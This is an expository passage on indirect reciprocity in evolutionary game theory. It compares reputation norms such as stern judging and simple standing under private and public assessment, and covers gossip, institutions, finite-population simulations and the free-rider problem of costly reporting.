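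Even under private assessment, the split can end when B next helps C. Under simple standing, A approves of anyone who helps, whatever A thinks of the recipient, and so thinks well of B again. Under stern judging, A condemns B for helping someone A considers bad, so each time B and C help each other, they confirm A's low opinion of both.

Hilbe and colleagues calculated how often a larger group recovers from one such disagreement if everyone sees every action and nobody makes another mistake. Under four of the leading eight norms (L1, L2, L3 and L5), the group always recovers. Under L4 and L7, it almost always does. Under stern judging (L6) and judging (L8), a group of 50 fails to recover one time in 50. In those cases, one player ends up thinking badly of everyone else, and everyone else thinks badly of that player.

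The time to recovery matters more, because new mistakes keep occurring. Under L1 and L3, the misjudged person is usually cleared the next time they are the donor, after about 50 interactions in a group of 50. Under stern judging and judging, recovery takes about 175 interactions on average. If observers misperceive 5 per cent of what they see, they make more than 400 new mistakes in that time.

### The 2018 simulations

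Hilbe and colleagues then let the norms compete in a population of 50 with b = 5 and c = 1. The donor and the recipient always saw what the donor did, and every other player saw it 90 per cent of the time. Each observer had a 5 per cent chance of mistaking help for refusal or the reverse. Players could use one of the leading eight norms, help everyone or help no one. They occasionally copied another player, more often one with a higher payoff, and on rare occasions tried a strategy at random. The table shows how much of the time the population used each strategy in the long run.

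| Norm available | That norm | Unconditional cooperation | Defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | 30% | 4% | 66% |
| L2, consistent standing | 89% | 0.3% | 11% |
| L3, simple standing | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99% |
| L4 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.8% |
| L5 | 0.5% | 0% | 99.5% |
| L6, stern judging | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| L7, staying | 24% | 6% | 70% |
| L8, judging | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The norms failed in different ways. Unconditional cooperators invaded L1, L3, L4 and L7. A single unconditional cooperator took over these populations with a probability of 10 to 15 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a mutant with no advantage. Defectors then replaced the unconditional cooperators, as they did under image scoring. Players using L1 or L7 could sometimes displace the defectors again.

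Under L3 to L6, the population hardly ever moved away from defection. These norms give a good reputation to a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient, so defectors can become good by refusing to help each other. When a third of the population defected, a third helped everyone and a third followed the norm in question, players using L3 or L4 considered 31 per cent of the defectors good, compared with 42 per cent under L5 and 50 per cent under L6 (stern judging).

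A norm can have a small long-run share and still be stable once it is common. L5 was rare because its users could not displace defectors, but each kind of mutant had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking over a population that used L5.

Stern judging was unstable even when everyone used it, and a single defector had a 40 per cent chance of taking over. Under the separate norm called judging, everyone came to think badly of everyone else and stopped helping, so its users earned the same as defectors.

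Only consistent standing did well against both rivals, but it did not produce full cooperation. In a population where everyone used it, players helped in fewer than 70 per cent of meetings once the error rate exceeded 5 per cent, even if everyone saw every action. Averaged over the evolutionary process, the cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65 per cent. Mutants whose norm differed from consistent standing in a single entry could sometimes invade.

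### Why stern judging fails and simple standing survives

Suppose that a share p of observers think well of a recipient, and that the donor helps. Under stern judging, observers who like the recipient approve of the donor and the others disapprove, except that a share μ of each group make an assessment error. The share who approve of the donor is then

p(1 − μ) + (1 − p)μ = ½ + (1 − 2μ)(p − ½)

With μ = 0.05, the gap between the donor's approval and one half is a tenth smaller than the recipient's. If a donor helps a recipient whom everyone likes, a second donor helps the first, and so on, approval falls to 67 per cent after ten steps and 56 per cent after twenty. Refusals also bring approval closer to one half. In the long run, half of the observers think well of any person, whatever that person does. With b = 5 and c = 1, a defector then earns 2.5 per round and a resident earns 2.

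Under simple standing, observers approve of any donor who helps, whatever they think of the recipient. Each act of help therefore restores agreement about the donor among all observers except the share μ who make an error.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki compared all 16 deterministic second-order norms under private assessment. Everyone saw every action, observers made assessment errors independently, and donors helped whoever they thought was good. Only three norms could be an ESS against the other 15. One of them is to think badly of everyone, which amounts to defection. Another is shunning, under which donors become bad by refusing a good recipient and by doing anything at all to a bad one. With an error rate of 10 per cent, shunning is stable only when b/c is between about 6.0 and 6.4, and its users rarely help. The third is simple standing, which at the same error rate is an ESS if

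1.92 < b/c < 4.38

Below this range, mutants who use image scoring invade. Above it, mutants who mean to think well of everyone invade.

### Why too large a benefit is a problem

Simple standing has an upper limit on b/c only under private assessment, because there a donor who thinks badly of a recipient may be the only one who does.

Suppose assessment errors are rare and everyone uses simple standing. A fraction μ of opinions are bad because a single observer misjudged someone who helped. A donor who holds such an opinion refuses to help the recipient, and nearly everyone else then condemns the donor. This happens in a fraction μ of meetings, so at any time about a fraction μ of people have a bad reputation with nearly everyone. About half of all bad opinions are therefore private mistakes, and the rest are widely shared.

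Leimar and Hammerstein's condition for standing is that, in a long game, refusing someone who looks bad is worthwhile only if c > vb, where v is the chance that the person is actually good. Under private assessment, v approaches one half rather than zero as errors become rarer, so refusing is then worthwhile only if b < 2c.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, prove that when assessment errors are rare and there are no execution errors, four of the leading eight norms (L1, L3, L4 and L7) resist both defectors and unconditional cooperators only if 1 < b/c < 2.

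This range is much narrower than the 1.92 to 4.38 for simple standing because the two studies consider different mutants. In the comparison of 16 norms, the mutants who try to think well of everyone still make assessment errors, so they sometimes refuse to help people whom everyone else likes. The unconditional cooperators in the study of the leading eight help regardless of their opinions. The payoff formulas give the following upper limits for simple standing.

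| Assessment errors | Meetings in which residents help | Upper limit on b/c if mutants always help | Upper limit on b/c if mutants try to think well of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 2.0 | 26 |
| 5% | 90% | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| 10% | 82% | 2.2 | 4.4 |

If both kinds of mutant can arise and the error rate is 10 per cent, simple standing is stable only when b is about twice c. This helps explain why unconditional cooperators invaded simple standing in the 2018 simulations, where b was five times c.

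The leading eight norms fall into three groups, depending on how observers judge donors who help a bad recipient:

| Norms | Good donor who helps a bad recipient | Bad donor who helps a bad recipient | Cooperation when assessment errors are rare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L3, L4, L7 | Good | Good or bad | Nearly full | Unconditional cooperators |
| L2, L5 | Bad | Good | About 80% | Incomplete cooperation |
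| L6, L8 | Bad | Bad | 50% or less | Defectors |

If observers approve of helping a bad recipient, they can agree about the donor even when they disagree about the recipient, but they also approve of unconditional cooperators. Condemning such help gives unconditional cooperators a bad reputation, but it also turns disagreements about recipients into disagreements about donors. L2 and L5 limit this spread because a bad donor can regain a good reputation by helping anyone. Defectors always invade stern judging, and they invade judging unless b is at least five to ten times c.

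### When opinions are independent

In these models, many people judge the same action at the same time, which correlates their opinions. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) also considers solitary observation, in which only one randomly chosen person sees each action. Different people's opinions of the same person are then statistically independent, and no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable.

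Consider Alice, who is about to help or refuse Bob while Charlie watches. Charlie will judge her by his own opinion of Bob. If opinions are independent, Alice's opinion of Bob tells her nothing about Charlie's, so she can't gain by treating Bob according to what she thinks of him. The help she can expect in future depends only on how often she helps. If she helps in a share y of meetings, her average payoff is

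(bP − c)y + a constant

where P is how much more likely she is to receive help from an observer if she helps than if she refuses. As when observers judge by the action alone, her best strategy is therefore to help everyone if bP > c and no one if bP < c.

Under simple standing with 5 per cent assessment errors, b = 5 and c = 1, the payoffs are:

| Player | Helps in | Receives help in | Payoff per round |
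|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 81% of meetings | 81% | 3.25 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 100% | 95% | 3.75 |
| Defector | 0% | 22% | 1.09 |

Defectors do badly, but unconditional cooperators invade. Even rare errors are harmful here, since an error rate of 1 per cent makes about 9 per cent of opinions bad.

If bP equals c exactly, every strategy earns the same, as under generous scoring.

The proof also covers higher-order norms and reputations with more than two values. It does not settle whether a mixture of three or more strategies could be stable. Perret, Krellner and Han (2021), in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, had searched all possible moral rules in a model with private assessment. They found many ESSs when nobody made mistakes and none when people did.

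Most communities fall between the extremes of independent and identical opinions. Murase and Hilbe describe this range with two numbers. The first, h, is the share of opinions that are good, and the second, h_G, is the probability that Charlie thinks well of Bob given that Alice does. If opinions are independent, h_G equals h, and if they are identical, it equals 1.

For simple standing, one can extend the argument about Alice to any degree of agreement. Let v now be the probability that Charlie thinks well of Bob when Alice thinks badly of him, which equals h(1 − h_G)/(1 − h). Alice gains by helping people she thinks good and refusing those she thinks bad if

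(1 − 2μ)vb < c < (1 − 2μ)h_G b

If opinions are independent, v and h_G both equal h, and no value of c satisfies the condition. If opinions are identical, v is 0 and h_G is 1, and the condition becomes the one for public assessment, (1 − 2μ)b > c. With b = 5, c = 1 and μ = 0.05, v has to be below 0.22, so when Alice thinks someone is bad, Charlie has to agree at least 78 per cent of the time.

### Generosity

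In repeated games between two players, occasional forgiveness helps repair the damage from mistakes. Schmid and colleagues tested whether this also works for the leading eight under the conditions of the 2018 simulations. Players with action generosity sometimes help a recipient they would normally refuse, and players with assessment generosity sometimes think well of someone they would normally condemn.

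Assessment generosity made L1 players' judgements less accurate. In a mixed population with perception errors of 5 per cent, they thought badly of each other 11.6 per cent of the time and well of defectors 7.5 per cent of the time. When they forgave 5 per cent of the people they would normally condemn, these figures rose to 12.5 and 13.9 per cent. A private decision to forgive acts like another error, because other observers don't know about it. If Alice forgives a defector and helps him, observers who have not forgiven him may condemn her, depending on the norm. If she expects others to help him too, she may condemn those who refuse.

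Action generosity does not create this problem, because all observers see the same act of help. It slightly reduced the share of L1 players who thought badly of each other, from 11.6 to 10.9 per cent. But it also gave defectors more help, and its overall effect on L1 was negative.

| Norm and kind of generosity | Share of time spent in defection or using the norm |
|---|---|
| L1, none | Defection 65.8% |
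| L1, action | Defection 67.0% |
| L1, assessment | Defection 78.6% |
| L7, none | L7 24.3% |
| L7, action | L7 27.4% |

Staying (L7) was the only norm that benefited from generosity, and it did best when players helped about 8 per cent of those they would normally refuse. Even then, defection remained the most common strategy. Consistent standing did best without generosity.

Generosity helps more under first-order norms, where a forgiving donor loses only c. Under many of the leading eight, a donor who helps someone whom others think bad can also lose their good reputation.

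### Finer scores and repeated observations

When reputations are only good or bad, a single misperception can turn a good person's reputation bad. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) instead gives players scores from −5 to +5, as in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, except that a score rises when an action is good under the norm and falls when it is bad. Players with a score of at least 0 count as good, and the norm then works as before.

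Someone with a score of +5 counts as bad only after receiving six more bad verdicts than good ones. If a person always deserves approval and an observer misperceives 5 per cent of their actions, the observer will think badly of them about one time in 47 million. If the only reputations were good and bad, this would happen one time in 20.

The other settings were the same as in the 2018 simulations. L1, L2 and L7 were each in use more than 80 per cent of the time, and L8 almost 70 per cent. Players helped in almost 90 per cent of meetings under L1, L2 and L7, and in more than 80 per cent even when the error rate was 10 per cent. L3 to L6 still lost to defectors. Schmid and colleagues therefore add a requirement to Ohtsuki and Iwasa's principles: a bad donor must not be able to gain approval by refusing to help a bad recipient. Half of the leading eight meet this requirement.

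An intermediate number of levels gave the most cooperation. Having more levels protects good people from mistakes, but it also lets someone who starts defecting receive help for longer before their score falls below the threshold. Going from two levels to three reduced the share of consistent standing from 89 to 46 per cent.

Finer scores do not remove the threat from unconditional cooperators either. When observers almost never make a lasting mistake, residents almost never refuse to help each other, so unconditional cooperators can spread by neutral drift. Cooperation is common in these simulations mainly because the successful norms often displace defectors after a collapse.

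Observers can also wait for several observations before judging. If each of three independent reports of an action is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.7 per cent of the time. Under simple standing, this would raise the share of meetings in which residents help from 90 to nearly 99 per cent. But residents would be no safer from unconditional cooperators, because the upper limit on b/c would remain about 2 even when errors are rare.

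### Gossip

Gossip can make opinions more similar even if it makes them no more accurate. Murase and Hilbe describe a 2024 model by Kawakatsu and others in which every player first judges every other player by one randomly chosen action. Players then talk in pairs about third parties, and one adopts the other's opinion. The model is close to solitary observation when there is no gossip, and with unlimited gossip everyone ends up with the same opinions, as under public assessment.

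Copying works by making Charlie more likely to share Alice's opinion of Bob, so that Alice can predict how Charlie will judge her. It does not change the expected share of good opinions, since a mistaken opinion is as likely to spread as a correct one.

Larger groups need more gossip per person to reach agreement. If opinions start out independent and players copy each other's opinions at random, a group of 50 halves its disagreements about one person after about 850 conversations about that person, or 17 per listener. A group of 500 would need about 170 per listener. This simple kind of gossip is therefore a more plausible source of agreement in small groups, unless some people's opinions reach many listeners at once.

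### A single public verdict

An institution can judge everyone and announce its verdicts to all listeners at once. If people adopt its opinions, they all agree, and the conditions for public assessment apply again, even if the institution is no more accurate than the people it replaces as judges.

Suppose that the institution assigns the wrong reputation 10 per cent of the time, and that individual observers do the same in a community without an institution. By Glynatsi and colleagues' condition, simple standing and stern judging are both stable under the institution for any b/c above 1.25, and players help in 90 per cent of meetings. With private opinions, stern judging is never stable. Players using simple standing help in 82 per cent of meetings, and unconditional cooperators invade if b/c exceeds about 2.2.

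People who know that the institution's verdict is wrong still have a reason to follow it, as long as others do. If the institution has wrongly declared Bob bad and Alice knows it, helping him would still bring her nothing, and under stern judging she would probably lose her good reputation. If it has wrongly declared him good, she does better to help him, because refusing would count against her.

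## Which norms spread in finite and structured populations

Several norms can be stable in the same community, and so can universal defection. Which of them becomes common also depends on chance and on whom people copy. In the 1998 model, for example, discriminators could pass the threshold x_min only through luck or the clustering of relatives. Theorists use models of finite populations to estimate how likely such luck is.

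### Counting the time spent under each norm

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, used a standard model of this kind with 50 players. It works in four steps:

1. All players use the same strategy, and a computer simulates many donation games to find their average payoff.
2. The computer picks a player at random, who compares payoffs with another random player and may copy that player's strategy.
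3. Very rarely, the player tries a random strategy instead. This mutant strategy either disappears or takes over the population before another mutant arises.
4. The computer finds the probability of a takeover for every pair of strategies. These probabilities determine how much time the population spends using each strategy in the long run.

In the second step, the probability of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−σd)), where d is how much more the other player earns and σ is the strength of selection. With σ = 1, this probability is 73 per cent if the other player earns 1 more and 27 per cent if they earn 1 less, so worse strategies can spread by luck.

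If a mutant always earns d more than the residents while it spreads, a single mutant takes over a population of N with probability

φ = (1 − e^(−σd))/(1 − e^(−σNd))

When d is 0, this probability is 1/N, or 2 per cent in a population of 50.

Suppose the only strategies are one norm, unconditional cooperation and defection. A single unconditional cooperator has a 2 per cent chance of taking over a population that uses the norm. A single defector has a 60 per cent chance of taking over a population of unconditional cooperators, and a single user of the norm has a 1 per cent chance of taking over a population of defectors. No other takeovers occur. The time spent in each state is inversely proportional to the probability of leaving it, so the population uses the norm 33 per cent of the time and defects 66 per cent of the time.

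If the norm's chance of displacing defectors is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, its share falls to 5 per cent, even though it is no easier to displace. Simple standing had this problem in Murase and Hilbe's simulations, where its users almost never took over a population of defectors.

### Weak selection and population size

Selection can favour a stable norm so weakly that selection has little effect. Suppose a community with public reputations uses simple standing, and 1 per cent of people have a bad reputation. An unconditional cooperator loses c relative to the residents only when the recipient is bad, so with c = 1 it earns 0.01 less per round than they do. The table gives the probability that a single mutant takes over, with σ = 1.

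| Mutant's payoff compared with residents | Population of 50 | Population of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 higher | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Equal | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 lower | 1.5% | 0.007% |
| 0.1 lower | 0.07% | Almost 0 |

In the population of 50, an unconditional cooperator who earns 0.01 less is three quarters as likely to take over as one who earns the same, but in the population of 500 it is only about one thirtieth as likely.

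Under stern judging, a donor who helps a bad recipient also loses a good reputation, which is worth b. With b = 5, the mutant then earns about 0.06 less than the residents, and its chance of taking over a population of 50 falls to 0.3 per cent.

*Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2016) compared the second-order norms under public assessment with b = 5 and c = 1. Everyone followed the same assessment rule, and the four possible action rules competed. Stern judging produced the most cooperation at every population size studied. Simple standing did worse in small communities, where defectors often displaced unconditional cooperators, but did about as well as stern judging in large ones.

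Simple standing caught up because donors failed in 8 per cent of their attempts to help, which left more bad recipients for discriminators to refuse. When errors are rare, discriminators and unconditional cooperators earn nearly the same even in a large population, and simple standing no longer catches up.

Under stern judging, the population spent about half of its time using the seemingly perverse rule of helping only people with a bad reputation. Players who follow this rule become bad by helping bad recipients, so they all stay bad and keep helping each other. Since stern judging stays the same when the labels "good" and "bad" are swapped, this is equivalent to the usual cooperation among good players.

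### Does more information help?

Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018), in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, studied fourth-order norms, which add the recipient's previous reputation to the information used by third-order norms. There are 65,536 (2¹⁶) such assessment rules and 256 action rules.

Simulations tested each assessment rule in a population of 50 players who started with random action rules and then copied one another. Reputations were public, each kind of error occurred 1 per cent of the time, and b was five times c. The measure of success was the share of meetings in which donors helped.

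A norm's complexity can be measured as the number of conditions in the shortest logical rule for when a donor gets a good reputation.

| Norm | A donor gets a good reputation if | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | the donor helped | 1 |
| Simple standing | the donor helped, or the recipient was bad | 2 |
| Stern judging | the donor helped and the recipient was good, or the donor refused and the recipient was bad | 4 |
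| Judging | the donor helped and the recipient was good, or the donor refused, the recipient was bad and the donor was good | 5 |

The most complex fourth-order norms have 32 conditions. Only about 0.2 per cent of the 65,536 norms led players to help in more than 90 per cent of meetings. Stern judging was among them, and none of the more complex norms did noticeably better. When each condition in a player's action rule reduced the player's payoff by 0.1, fourth-order norms no longer promoted cooperation.

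The successful fourth-order norms shared a pattern for judging donors when the recipient's present and previous reputations are the same. Donors become good if they help a recipient who has stayed good, and bad if they refuse. Good donors stay good if they refuse to help a recipient who has stayed bad, and become bad if they help.

Only four of the leading eight norms (L2, L5, L6 and L8) fit this pattern, because the other four let a good donor help a bad recipient without blame. The same four remained highly cooperative when players could use all 256 action rules. Simple standing, which is not one of them, does well when players have fewer action rules to choose from. It probably does worse with the full set because that set allows more mutants who sometimes help bad recipients, and these mutants lose very little under this norm.

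The result depends heavily on public reputations, since cooperation under L6 and L8 breaks down when people hold private opinions.

Another way to add information is to allow a third, neutral reputation. Murase, Kim and Baek (2022), in *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, searched more than thirty billion norms with three reputations for those that are cooperative and stable. The successful norms follow four rules, and the behaviour of the leading eight is a special case of these rules. The search did not test how easily a norm spreads.

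### Local reputations and local copying

In large communities, people may know only their neighbours' reputations and copy only their neighbours' behaviour. Podder, Righi and Takács (2021), in *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, simulated players on a random network with b = 2 and c = 1. Any two players could meet, and each learned the other's reputation by asking one of the other's neighbours, chosen at random. Neighbours saw a given interaction with probability δ. Players could switch only between defection and one of the leading eight norms, and on average one new defector appeared every ten time steps.

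The eight norms fell into three groups, depending on what happens when two bad players meet:

| Norms | Rule when a bad donor meets a bad recipient | Resistance to defectors |
|---|---|---|
| L7, L8 | The donor refuses and stays bad whatever they do | Strongest |
| L1, L2 | The donor helps and becomes good | Intermediate |
| L3, L4, L5, L6 | The donor refuses and becomes good | Weakest |

When players copied the strategy with the best average payoff in the whole population, L3 to L6 needed δ to be above about 0.4 for almost full cooperation, while the other norms worked with less information. L3 to L6 fail first because defectors can gain good reputations by refusing to help each other, as Hilbe and colleagues found in 2018. L1 and L2 don't allow this, but under these norms a resident who has lost their good reputation by mistake will help defectors in order to regain it.

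Local reputations did little harm when neighbours saw enough interactions. Local copying often slowed the spread of defection, because only a few neighbours in a sparse network can see and copy a successful defector. Under L3 to L6, defectors began to win at 25 per cent of the initial population when players copied the best strategy overall, but only at 40 per cent when they copied their most successful neighbour. Cooperation with local copying remained stable in populations of up to 800, the largest that Podder and colleagues studied systematically.

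The ranking is less reliable for the other four norms because the main tests did not include unconditional cooperators, which are the chief threat to L1 and L7 under private assessment.

Stern judging does even worse if players use information from their own networks to judge each other's past partners. Righi and Takács (2018), in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated such players alongside simpler strategies, and those who used stern judging always died out. Players started with no record and acted at random, so early judgements were often misleading, and later ones built on them. Treating a partner as that partner had last treated a shared acquaintance was simpler and did better. This rule also usually did better than using information from any of the partner's acquaintances.

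### Letting all the norms compete

Most of these simulations gave everyone the same assessment rule. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* points out that this is standard practice, although experiments show that people's norms differ. Murase and Hilbe instead let all 2,080 distinct norms of up to third order compete under private assessment, using about 550 million simulations on a supercomputer.

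With b = 5, c = 1 and an assessment error rate of 1 per cent, players helped in fewer than 20 per cent of meetings. With second-order norms alone, players almost never cooperated. But L1, L2 and L7 all did well when each competed only with unconditional cooperation and defection.

Adding more norms created new ways for cooperation to collapse. L2 resists unconditional cooperators, but users of L3 or L4 earn more than users of L2 and can displace them. L3 and L4 can also replace L1 and L7 by chance, since their users earn almost the same. Unconditional cooperators can then drift in, and defectors displace them. Testing a norm against only two rivals can therefore greatly overstate its stability.

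Cooperation was much more common when Murase and Hilbe divided the population into many groups of 50. Players interacted only within their group and usually copied its members, but occasionally copied an outsider. With third-order norms, nearly everyone cooperated over a wide range of benefits and error rates, and L1 and a close variant were usually the most common norms. With second-order norms alone, players usually helped less than half the time.

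Suppose one group uses L1 and earns nearly 4 per player, while another defects and earns 0. With σ = 1, a defector who compares payoffs with a member of the L1 group copies that person 98 per cent of the time, while a member of the L1 group who compares payoffs with a defector copies the defector only 2 per cent of the time. L1 also has a good chance of taking over a group of defectors once one member has adopted it.

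A few groups of defectors always remained, and they protected cooperation by keeping unconditional cooperators from becoming common across the groups. A group of unconditional cooperators earns as much as an L1 group, but defection spreads through it once a member copies a defector's strategy. With too few groups, this protection failed and cooperation broke down. Nowak and Sigmund had found a similar effect in a single population, where frequent invasion attempts by defectors kept discriminators from disappearing through drift.

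### Competition between groups with different norms

Other models of competing groups favour stern judging. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) simulated 64 tribes of 64 members each. Every tribe had its own third-order assessment rule, and players with higher payoffs left more copies of their action rule within the tribe. Occasionally two tribes came into conflict, and each entry in the loser's assessment rule had some chance of changing to the winner's. Stern judging emerged over a range of benefits, both when the tribe with the higher average payoff always won and when the outcome depended partly on luck. However, reputations within each tribe were public and errors occurred only once in a thousand cases.

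The model in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) also favours stern judging. Members of a group share their opinions through gossip but also play with outsiders. As Murase and Hilbe point out, perfect agreement within groups makes this close to public assessment, whereas their own model, in which opinions are private, favours L1.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, analysed the competition between two such gossip groups, A and B, whose members are all discriminators. Players gradually move to the group with the higher average payoff. Let g(A,B) be the share of B's members whom group A considers good. If the groups are equally large, A's members earn more than B's if

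(b − c)[g(A,A) − g(B,B)] + (b + c)[g(B,A) − g(A,B)] > 0

The first term concerns help within groups, where the same group gains b and loses c. The second concerns help between groups, where one group gains b and another loses c.

By a rough calculation with execution and assessment errors of 2 per cent each, a group using stern judging and a group using simple standing each think well of 96 per cent of their own members. Stern judgers think well of only 75 per cent of the simple-standing group, while that group thinks well of 83 per cent of stern judgers. Since members of both groups cooperate about equally well among themselves, stern judging spreads here almost entirely because its users receive more help from outsiders than they give.

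### When the environment changes or players learn

Jiang and colleagues also let the payoffs depend on a shared resource, such as a fish stock, whose state n runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (abundant). Helping costs nc and refusing costs (1 − n)c, so at n = 1 this is the usual donation game. Discriminators then outcompete defectors once their share of the population exceeds

(c/b)(2n − 1)/[(1 − μe)(1 − 2μ)]

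With b = 2, c = 1 and error rates of 2 per cent, this threshold is 53 per cent at n = 1 and 27 per cent at n = 0.75. If n is below 0.5, a single discriminator can invade.

The resource recovers when players help often enough and declines otherwise. If defectors are common, it declines until players do better by helping than by refusing. Discriminators then spread, and the resource recovers. Under stern judging, simple standing and shunning, discriminators took over from almost any starting mix, as long as the resource responded strongly enough to cooperation. Under image scoring, defectors could still take over.

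Feedback thus solves the problem of how the first discriminators become common, but mainly because the model assumes that refusing becomes disadvantageous in hard times. That is plausible for overfishing, where everyone suffers if nobody holds back, but less so for a personal favour, which a poor donor may find harder to give.

Players who learn from experience can also escape defection by chance. Geng and colleagues found that learners who updated their behaviour after fewer interactions left mutual defection sooner, because small samples are less reliable. Their game had no reputations, and cooperating was best if the other player also cooperated.

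Reputation can also affect whom people learn from. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), players with a low reputation rely mostly on their own experience, while those with a high reputation give more weight to information from neighbours. Cooperation increased even though reputation did not directly reward helping.

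## The cost of judging others

So far we have assumed that someone watches each donor, judges the action under the norm and tells everyone else, all without losing anything. If this work takes time or effort, a new kind of selfish mutant can appear. It helps good recipients and refuses bad ones, as the norm requires, but leaves the watching, judging and reporting to others. Such a player can be called an evader.

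### Why evaders spread

Suppose that in every round each player acts once as donor, once as recipient and once as the only observer of someone else's action. Reporting the action makes the observer's judgment public but lowers the observer's payoff by k = 0.05. If the observer doesn't report, the donor keeps their old reputation. A donation gives the recipient b = 5 and lowers the donor's payoff by c = 1. When nearly everyone has a good reputation, a player who donates and reports gets 5 − 1 − 0.05 = 3.95 per round, and one who donates but doesn't report gets 4.

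Evaders keep their good reputation because observers judge only how people treat recipients. A report that exposes a defector saves the next donor from wasting c, but in a large population the reporter is almost never that donor.

Evaders earn k more than reporters, regardless of how many others report. If z is the share of players who report, the replicator equation gives dz/dt = −kz(1 − z). With k = 0.05, z falls from 99 to 6 per cent in about 146 generations. With k = 0.01 the decline takes five times as long, but z still falls towards zero. Errors protect the standing strategy against unconditional cooperators by creating bad recipients for it to refuse, but they don't protect it against evaders, who refuse those recipients too.

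Evaders are harmless while enough others report. Suppose that the game lasts five rounds on average, so that ω = 0.8. A donor who refuses a good recipient saves 1 and can expect to lose bωz/(1 − ω + ωz) in later help:

| Share of players who report | Later help lost by refusing once |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 |
| 50% | 3.3 |
| 10% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 0.2 |

Once fewer than one player in 16 reports, refusing to help yields a higher payoff than helping, and defectors spread. Longer games lower this threshold, but the share of reporters eventually falls below any threshold.

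Suzuki and Kimura (2013), in *Indirect reciprocity is sensitive to costs of information transfer*, proved that natural selection favours players who never report, under every norm of up to third order and for any b and c. They also simulated 200 players with eleven possible scores, under image scoring, simple standing and stern judging. When reporting was free, cooperation grew as c fell and lives became longer. A reporting cost of 1 per cent of b destroyed cooperation under all three norms. Reporting costs also made cooperation impossible when the recipient, instead of a bystander, made the report.

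One remedy is to add a second observer who can lower the score of anyone who fails to report. When Suzuki and Kimura tested this, cooperation returned only if the second observer bore no cost. Otherwise players avoided that duty too, and a third observer would face the same problem.

Their simulations may overstate the damage from very small costs, because the better of two randomly drawn players always reproduced, however small its lead. With the copying rule from the finite-population models and σ = 1, an evader who saves 0.01 per round takes over a population of 50 with a probability of 2.5 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a mutant with no advantage. In a population of 500, the probabilities are 1 per cent and 0.2 per cent. Judging that costs very little could therefore last a long time in a small community.

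### Making evasion unprofitable

Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, proposed collecting the cost in advance. Each round begins with a payment towards a shared assessment system. Those who pay get a "nice" label and those who don't get a "nasty" one. Discriminators then help only people who are both good and nice, so evaders, defectors and unconditional cooperators get nothing. Under simple standing and stern judging, a community of paying discriminators is stable if

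(1 − μe)(b − c)/(1 + μe) > k

The left side is what each member gains from mutual help, after allowing for failed attempts. With b = 5, c = 1 and μe = 0.05, it is 3.6, so even a costly system could survive.

This works where the second observer failed because collecting a payment already reveals who paid. Sasaki and colleagues compare it to automatic payment of utility bills. However, a player who pays but also helps good people who haven't paid earns the same as the residents when everyone pays, so such players can spread by random drift and make evasion profitable again. Preliminary results suggest that errors at the payment stage would stop them from spreading, much as execution errors protect standing.

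Organisations could also sell the information. *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (Nakamura and Dieckmann, 2016) models two competing monitors that each charge discriminators a fee. A monitor observes a share of all actions at its own expense and invents the remaining records at no cost. Clients compare how well they do with each monitor, and the less popular monitor copies the other's fee and effort. If clients change monitors much faster than they change their own behaviour, the monitors have to provide real information. Reliable monitoring can then develop even if the monitors begin by inventing everything, provided there are enough discriminators.

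The results depended on how the monitors judged. Under image scoring, more accurate information only exposed more discriminators who had refused defectors, so clients stopped wanting it and cooperation collapsed. Stern judging needed less competition between monitors than simple standing, and it won when the two norms competed directly. But stern monitors had to watch much more closely, and players cooperated less, because disagreements spread between stern monitors as they do between private observers. Nakamura and Dieckmann's model also leaves out people who get a verdict from a friend who paid for it, and they would again be evaders.

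Santos, Pacheco and Santos (2018), in *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*, found a way to reward reporting directly. In their model the recipient decides whether to report, and donors can usually foresee that decision. Helping a silent recipient earns no credit, so donors do best to help only good people who will report. Anyone who wants help then has to be a reporter. If donors guess wrongly with probability τ, reporting pays when roughly

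(1 − 2τ)b > cR

where cR is the cost of a report. With b = 5 and τ = 0.1, the left side is 4.

In Suzuki and Kimura's model, recipients had no incentive to report because donors couldn't tell who would do so. Santos and colleagues simulated 50 players with 32 possible strategies and found substantial cooperation only under stern judging and simple standing. Under stern judging, some cooperation remained even when reporting cost a fifth as much as helping and donors misjudged one recipient in ten. The incentive to report breaks down when players also begin to help people who don't report. When everyone reports, this change is nearly neutral, and errors slightly favour it. Online marketplaces could help people predict who will report by showing how often each customer has left reviews.

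### Judging less often

Observers could also save effort by judging only some actions. In the five-round example, if they report one action in four, a donor who refuses to help still loses 2.5 in later help and saves only 1. Under staying, which leaves donors' reputations unchanged when the recipient is bad, observers need not evaluate those donors. But this saves little effort in a community where few recipients are bad, and observers must still find out which ones are. Both methods reduce the evader's advantage but don't eliminate it.

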